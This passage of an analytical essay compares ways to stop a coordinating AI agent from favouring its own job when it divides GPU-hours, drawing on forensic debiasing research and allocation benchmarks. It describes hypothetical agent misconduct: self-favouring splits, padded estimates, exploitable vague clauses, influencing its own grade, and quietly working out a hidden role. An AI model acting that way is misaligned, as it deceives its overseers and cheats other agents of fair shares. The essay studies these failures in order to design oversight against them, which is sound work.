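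Repeated runs can be necessary even when the average is stable. When Chacón Sartori ran one experiment three times with Claude Haiku 4.5, the pair's overall pass rates varied by less than 2 points, but its results on single tasks had standard deviations of up to 51 points. Repeated runs also can't replace new cases, because even a thousand runs of the same ten cases would reveal little about any others.

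The number of cases needed depends on how much the difference between two conditions varies from case to case. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had 27 pairs of scores from before and after models revised the software that runs them. The changes had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so 27 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 6.4 points. Halving the effect quadruples the number of pairs needed. If allocation cases varied as much, the invented net gain of 5 points from masking would take about 45 cases to detect, and the capability loss of 1 point about 1,100.

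The experimenter should therefore decide in advance how large a loss of capability would matter. About 280 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point loss. If a small experiment finds no significant difference between N's two scores, withholding could still reduce capability. The amount of bias removed, *B* − *R*, is harder to measure than the net gain because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. If all four are equally noisy and vary independently, measuring it with the same precision takes about twice as many cases.

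Sample-size calculators can give too few questions here. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common mistake in which users correct for pairing but count the noise of only one of the two models. In its example, about 1,028 questions are needed, and the mistake gives half that.

An easy way to catch such errors is to run N with full information twice and analyze the second set of runs as if it came from S. The true bias loss is then zero. If the experimenter repeats this check and finds a significant bias loss much more often than the stated error rate, the error bars are too narrow.

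## When partial disclosure is the better design

Instead of simply hiding or showing everything, a designer can mask the role, reveal it later, blur the needs, hand the decision to another agent, or show everything and check the result. To compare these designs, suppose the coordinator with the 100 GPU-hours also has to assign a chore. The two agents' jobs read the same dataset, and one agent must clean it first, which takes that agent away from its own job for an afternoon. The coordinator can divide the hours in any proportion, but only one agent can do the cleaning.

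### Role masking, and the details that give the owner away

In role masking, a program outside the coordinator collects both agents' needs, deadlines and skills, rewrites them in one format, and labels the jobs A and B in random order. The prompt also states that one job is the coordinator's own. The coordinator returns a split and says whether A's owner or B's should clean the data.

In the GPU-hours model, this removed the self-favouring without making the split worse, provided that the list was complete and the coordinator couldn't identify itself on it. The chore makes the second condition harder to meet. The list should include the fact that B's owner has cleaned this dataset before, because that agent will do it faster. But if the coordinator remembers cleaning it, the entry reveals its role. Deleting the entry would keep the role hidden but make the assignment worse.

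Statisticians have a similar problem when they compare treated and untreated people in observational data. The common guidance is to choose the comparison before seeing the outcomes, so that they can't fish for a result. Fisher (2020), in *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping*, showed that analysts who can't see the outcomes may still produce about as much bias as those who can, if the background data lets them roughly predict the outcomes.

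Some knowledge never reaches the list because nobody thought to ask for it. For example, the coordinator may have noticed that its simulations slow down after the first 20 hours. One partial remedy is to have every agent write notes on its job before it learns that hours are short or who will divide them, so that it has less reason to pad the figures. This only works if the agent doesn't see the shortage coming, and the notes still need rewriting so that the coordinator won't recognise its own.

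### Needs in coarse bands

Bands make a distinctive need less distinctive because the program reports that a job should get a range, such as 40 to 60 hours, instead of an exact figure, such as 41. A coordinator that knew its role would take the midpoint plus its extra hours, so bands must be combined with a mask that hides its role.

Bands hide little when there are only two jobs. Suppose the ideal share for the coordinator's job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 hours, and the coordinator remembers the figure. With an exact list, it always recognises its job. With five bands of 20 hours, the two jobs fall in the same band only if the ideal share is between 40 and 60, which happens a fifth of the time. The coordinator then can't tell the jobs apart and splits the hours evenly, for an average loss of 33. Otherwise, it still recognises its job and takes its extra hours. With a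 bias of 10 hours, the bands reduce the expected loss only from 100 to 87.

A longer queue makes it harder for a coordinator to identify its own job. If each of ten jobs is equally likely to fall in any of the five bands, a coordinator told its own band would pick out its job 45% of the time.

If the coordinator has no memory of its job, the bands only remove information, and the average loss rises from 0 to 33. Coarse labels can also mislead an allocator that trusts them too much, as one of the experiments below shows.

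### Delayed disclosure and sequential unmasking

Delayed disclosure starts with the same masked list. The coordinator commits to a split and learns which job is its own only after an outside program has recorded that split. Forensic laboratories already use this order, partly because of a famous mistake.

After the Madrid train bombing, senior FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) describe the error in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*. The examiners had compared Mayfield's prints with the print from the scene without first analysing each one alone. An official review concluded that this had probably encouraged circular reasoning, in which the known print shapes what the examiner sees in the unknown one. The examiners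 also knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list, and the colleagues who checked the match knew what the first examiner had decided. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on working in a fixed direction, partly in response to that review.

*Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter about DNA evidence, proposed that examiners analyse and document the trace from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's sample. They could still change their first analysis afterwards, as long as they documented the change.

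Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because documenting a change reveals a possible bias but doesn't prevent it. Itiel Dror, who studies bias in expert judgement at University College London, and his co-authors called their stricter version linear sequential unmasking. Examiners record how confident they are in their first analysis and can then revise it only within limits. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or allow additions but no deletions. It might let examiners revise judgements they had marked as uncertain, but forbid changes to confident ones or refer those changes to a second examiner who doesn't know the context.

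*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to expert decisions of any kind. It has examiners start with the information that is most relevant, most objective and least likely to bias them. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet with five-point ratings. A suspect's confession gets a 5 for both biasing power and irrelevance, so a fingerprint examiner should never hear of it. The suspect's prints get a 4 for biasing power but only a 1 for irrelevance, because the examiner can't do the comparison without them.

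The owner's name biases the GPU coordinator's split and adds almost nothing to it. The exact needs are useful for the split, but they can also bias it by giving the owner away. A designer could therefore have the coordinator choose a rule for dividing the hours before it sees either job, apply the rule to the banded needs, adjust the result once it sees the exact needs, and learn its role last. Fixing the rule first stops the coordinator from choosing a proportional split after learning that its own job is big.

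### How good the forensic evidence is

There is good evidence that context biases examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Some of those changes may have been noise, since Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite another study in which experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. But a systematic review quoted in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias.

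There is much less evidence that a fixed order removes the bias. Quigley-McBride and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that discussion of the method had so far been conceptual. A preregistered experiment on criminal risk assessment, *Bias is persistent* (2025), found that presenting case information in sequence didn't protect assessors against contextual bias. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* still calls the approach promising. In *A Digital Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded Toolkit for Information Management In Forensic Psychology*, Stephens and Neal (2026) plan to have about 600 licensed evaluators use a digital version on mock cases. Their abstract mentions patterns of use and feedback, but not whether the evaluators' judgements improve.

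The negative result is weaker evidence against delayed disclosure than it looks. In a risk assessment, the assessor gives a final judgement after seeing everything, so the biasing facts can influence it. Learning its role can't bias a coordinator's split if the split is already locked. Delayed disclosure resembles the experiment only if the coordinator can reopen the split afterwards.

Critics also dispute how much harm context does and whether hiding it is wise. *Do Observer Effects Matter?* criticizes a 2014 paper by Langenburg and colleagues for playing down the problem, and says that paper's method of scoring cases looks subjective. Others argue that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* answers them with a model by William Thompson, in which irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, which can markedly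 raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. This is a good reply when the context is irrelevant, but it doesn't help much in deciding which context is irrelevant.

The pathologist who performed George Floyd's autopsy declined to watch the video of his restraint beforehand, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, object that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point for the investigation and that nobody should hide them at any stage. A designer who hides a deadline because it might identify the coordinator's job could make the same kind of mistake.

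Kunkler and Roy (2023), in *Reducing the impact of cognitive bias in decision making*, warn that people can't unsee biasing information, and advise forensic examiners to record what they learned and when. Language models have an advantage here, since the designer can discard a session and start again from a clean copy if a coordinator's prompt reveals its role too early.

### Carrying out a plan made without knowing one's role

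A masked coordinator can decide that B's owner will clean the data, but nobody can start cleaning until the coordinator knows whether it owns B. Once it learns its role, it may have both good and selfish reasons to change the plan. For example, the list may have said that its simulations needed 30 hours, when it knows from watching them that they need 40.

Suppose the listed figure for the coordinator's ideal share is off by 10 hours, as often too high as too low, and the coordinator discovers the error once it learns its role. It then wants the correct number of hours plus its usual extra. The average loss depends on what changes the designer allows:

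| Changes allowed after the role is known | Bias of 5 hours | Bias of 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| The coordinator may only give hours back | 62.5 | 100 |
| Up to 10 hours either way | 12.5 | 200 |
| Any | 25 | 400 |

With a small bias, the 10-hour cap works best. If the coordinator's job needs 10 hours more than listed, the coordinator asks for 15, gets 10 and ends up with the right share. If its job needs 10 hours fewer, it gives back 5 and keeps 5 too many. With a bias of 20 hours, the same cap loses twice as much as a locked split, so it is worth estimating the bias before allowing upward changes. The cautious choice is to let the coordinator only give hours back, which can never do worse than locking the split.

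Review is another option. The coordinator submits a request such as "job A needs 10 more hours because it slows down after the first 20", an outside program removes the owner's name, and a second agent approves or rejects it. This follows Dror and colleagues' blind second examiner. The reviewer needs access to the logs, because otherwise it can only judge how well the request is written.

If a designer also borrows their rule that uncertain judgements are easier to revise, the coordinator will have a reason to mark every split as uncertain, because it does the revising itself. Roger Koppl modelled this kind of strategy among forensic examiners, who in his account consider whether later information will overturn them when they choose a confidence label. He concluded that the labels' benefit depends on how the laboratory treats errors. Biedermann and Gittelson (2019), in *Commentary on "Strategic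 choice in linear sequential unmasking"*, reply that experiments are needed to determine whether the labels help, and that examiners should care about being right, not about being overturned.

One suggestion is to score the coordinator's stated probabilities against what happens. If it says there is an 80% chance that the training run will finish in its allotted hours, its penalty is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the run finishes and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The coordinator minimizes its expected penalty by stating the probability it believes. This works only if the coordinator cares more about its score than about the chance to reopen the split, which is hard to guarantee.

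Vague plans cause a subtler problem. Suppose the masked coordinator adds a clause that lets "the coordinating agent" reassign unused hours as it sees fit. The coordinator doesn't know whether it owns A or B, but it knows it will apply the clause, which favours it either way. The mask therefore gives it no reason to leave the clause out. The designer should require a plan that refers only to A's owner and B's owner and specifies exact hours and tasks.

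The split also has to be enforceable. A scheduler outside the coordinator's control can cut each job off at its quota, but a quota can't make an agent clean a dataset carefully. If the coordinator gets that chore, it can rush it, and if the other agent gets it, the coordinator may judge the result harshly. An automatic test of the cleaned data, written before anyone knows who will do the work, would help with both problems.

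Finally, a mask stops working once the coordinator has learned that it runs the simulations, because it will recognise them in next week's queue. The designer can make each new split in a fresh session without the earlier history, but that session also lacks the coordinator's experience of the job, which makes it nearly a separate allocator.

### A separate allocator with its own ideas about fairness

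In the fourth design, each agent submits its needs to a disinterested allocator, which sets the split, assigns the chore and announces both. No agent has to forget anything, and the coordinator can execute the plan immediately. The design loses whatever the agents know but didn't write down.

The allocator has no stake, but it can still have preferences about who should get what. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* tested 20 models in this role. Each divided streams of 50 questions among 12 smaller models of very unequal ability, where getting a question to answer counts as a benefit, like getting work. The score multiplies efficiency (correct answers for the computing cost) by evenness, which is 1 if every recipient gets equally many questions and approaches 0 if one recipient gets them all. These are some of the averages:

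| Allocator | Evenness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| GPT-5 High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of the most efficient recipients so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

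Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice, and the simple rule of picking whoever has had the fewest questions beat them all. This ranking depends on how the score is defined. All 20 models were more efficient than random choice but less even, so someone who only wanted correct answers would have preferred any of them to random choice. The benchmark paper concludes that most models lean towards total output at the expense of equality.

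The models also weren't especially good at producing output. The efficiency rule produced nearly twice as much as the best model. One reason may be that the models saw only the three latest turns of the history, while the simple rules used running totals. Part of the shortfall could therefore be a capability cost rather than a preference. Another reason is that the models ranked highest for general conversation relied more on the recipients' starting ratings than on their later performance. The same could happen when needs are disclosed in coarse bands, if the allocator keeps relying on a band after the logs contradict it.

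Small changes to the prompt changed how these models allocated resources. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence rationale lowered its evenness from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equal distribution, or threatening penalties for inequality, raised evenness by an average of 0.08 across the ten models tested. Efficiency usually fell, by an average of about 7 points for rewards and 6 for threats. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to the threat, gaining 0.23 in evenness and losing 17.92 points in efficiency.

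The experimenters wrote these prompts. If a claimant could write something similar into its job description, it might also sway the allocator, though the benchmark didn't test that. The safest arrangement is to put the criterion in the allocator's instructions and let claimants submit only figures in fixed fields. If the criterion is simple enough to write as a formula, a short program can apply it instead of a model.

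In the GPU-hours model, an allocator that favors equal shares and gives a job 40 hours when it should get 30 does as much damage as a coordinator that gives its own job 10 extra hours. A separate allocator is therefore an improvement only if its misjudgements and missing information together do less harm than the coordinator's bias.

Partial disclosure also depends on honest reports. The rules discussed earlier can make exaggeration pointless in some cases. In others, the designer may want to reward accurate reports, and must then decide who judges accuracy. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that an adviser's report should be able to influence the decision but not the evidence used to grade the report. If the allocator grades the coordinator's estimate using the coordinator's own account of how the simulations went, the coordinator can influence its own grade. Execution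 logs or hidden tests would be better evidence.

Della Penna gives a condition under which honest advice survives:

γ > *D* + 2*L*ε.

Here γ is the reward an adviser would lose by misreporting if it had no influence over its grade, and *D* is what it could gain by swaying the decision. *L* measures how strongly the reward depends on the grading evidence, and ε, between 0 and 1, is how far the adviser's own report can shift that evidence. Suppose γ is 5, *D* is 3 and *L* is 10. With ε at 0.05, the right-hand side is 4, which is less than γ, so the adviser does better by reporting honestly. With ε at 0.15, the right-hand side is 6 and the guarantee fails. Doubling the reward restores it, because γ and *L* both double, which raises γ to 10 and the right-hand side to only 9. With ε at 0.3, the term 2*L*ε alone is 6, which exceeds γ, and it grows in proportion to γ as the reward grows, so no reward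 is large enough.

### Showing everything and swapping the roles

The last design withholds nothing from the coordinator, which sees both jobs and knows which is its own. The designer then runs a role-swap test by exchanging the owners in a second session. Freeman and Strömmer recommend something close to this for death investigations. They imagine a large black man kneeling on the neck of a slight, handcuffed white woman who then dies, and ask whether investigators would still treat the fentanyl in her blood as a cause of death.

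Swapping which job the coordinator owns can correct the bias in the hours as well as measure it. If job A should get 30 hours and the bias is 10, the coordinator gives A 40 hours when it owns A and 20 when it owns B. Averaging the two gives the correct 30.

The chore assignments from the two sessions can't be averaged. If the coordinator gives the chore to the other agent in both sessions, the designer learns that the coordinator is avoiding it but not who should do it. A fixed rule, such as giving the chore to whichever agent has the later deadline, can settle those cases.

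One of the two sessions has to give the coordinator a false role. There is an objection to deceiving it, and it may also not believe the prompt if its context is full of simulation code. It might then favour the simulations in both sessions. Averaging the answers would leave the whole bias in place, and the gap between them would suggest there was none. Removing the code from both sessions makes the swap more credible, but it also removes the first-hand knowledge that was a reason for showing everything. The swap therefore has the same weakness as the mask and needs twice as many runs.

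### Which design suits which case

The designs can now go into one calculation. Suppose the ideal share has a standard deviation of 20 hours, the list is off by 10 hours in either direction, and the coordinator knows the correct figure for its own job whenever it can tell which job that is. It works out its role in 25% of cases from exact needs and in 10% from 20-hour bands (which is optimistic with only two jobs). The separate allocator misjudges the split by 10 hours on top of the error in the list. These are invented figures, and the expected losses are:

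| Design | Bias of 5 hours | Bias of 20 hours | Bias of 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role masking, split locked | 81 | 175 | 300 |
| Delayed disclosure, changes of up to 10 hours | 16 | 250 | 375 |
| Role masking with needs in 20-hour bands | 123 | 160 | 210 |
| Separate allocator | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Full disclosure, average of two swapped answers | 81 | 175 | 300 |
| Full disclosure, no check | 25 | 400 | 900 |
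| Full withholding, with no leakage | 400 | 400 | 400 |

(For the swap, the table assumes that the coordinator sees through the false role as often as it sees through the mask.)

When the coordinator's bias is small, the designer should let it use what it knows and only cap its changes. As the bias grows, leakage does more damage, and preventing it becomes worth the loss of some detail. When the bias is large, even an imperfect third agent does better. The third agent's loss doesn't depend on how selfish the coordinator is, so using one is also reasonable when nobody has measured the bias.

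Which design is better depends on who knows the needs. If the logs contain nearly everything, the separate allocator loses little, and the main objection to it is the cost of running another agent. If the important facts exist only in the coordinator's experience, the designer should keep the coordinator involved and concentrate on reviewing its changes. The designer should measure leakage on the actual queue by asking the masked model to guess its role. The coordinator's job may be well hidden among twenty similar fine-tuning runs, but it will be easy to identify if it is the only set of simulations in the queue.

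The choice also depends on whether anyone can correct the split later. If the hours are divided every day, the other agent can complain, and a biased split today affects only one day's work. A training run that can't resume after an interruption needs the right allocation the first time. That is a reason to have a masked coordinator or a separate allocator make the split, lock it, and hold back some hours in case the list was wrong.

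Withholding all job details makes the most sense when every job needs roughly the same number of hours, because the details then add little to the split and mainly help the coordinator identify its own job. An even split also gives claimants no reason to exaggerate their needs, and anyone can check it. Telling the coordinator to ignore details it has already seen is less reliable than withholding them. *Bias is persistent* cites a meta-analysis covering 8,474 people in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts despite instructions to ignore it, and in earlier experiments, asking language models to be neutral often did not help. But a designer who wants an even split can program one, so there is seldom a reason to withhold everything from a model and then ask it to decide.

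The argument for full disclosure is strongest when needs vary widely, the coordinator knows things that no list contains, and somebody can catch and correct a bad split. Withholding requires the designer to know in advance which facts matter, and the Floyd autopsy shows how badly that can go. Hiding the coordinator's role may also give false comfort, because a more capable model will probably be better at working out its role and no more likely to mention that it has. If the role is disclosed, the designer can measure the direction and size of the coordinator's bias and subtract it. That correction works only while the bias stays steady, so the designer has to measure it again whenever the model or the kind of job changes.
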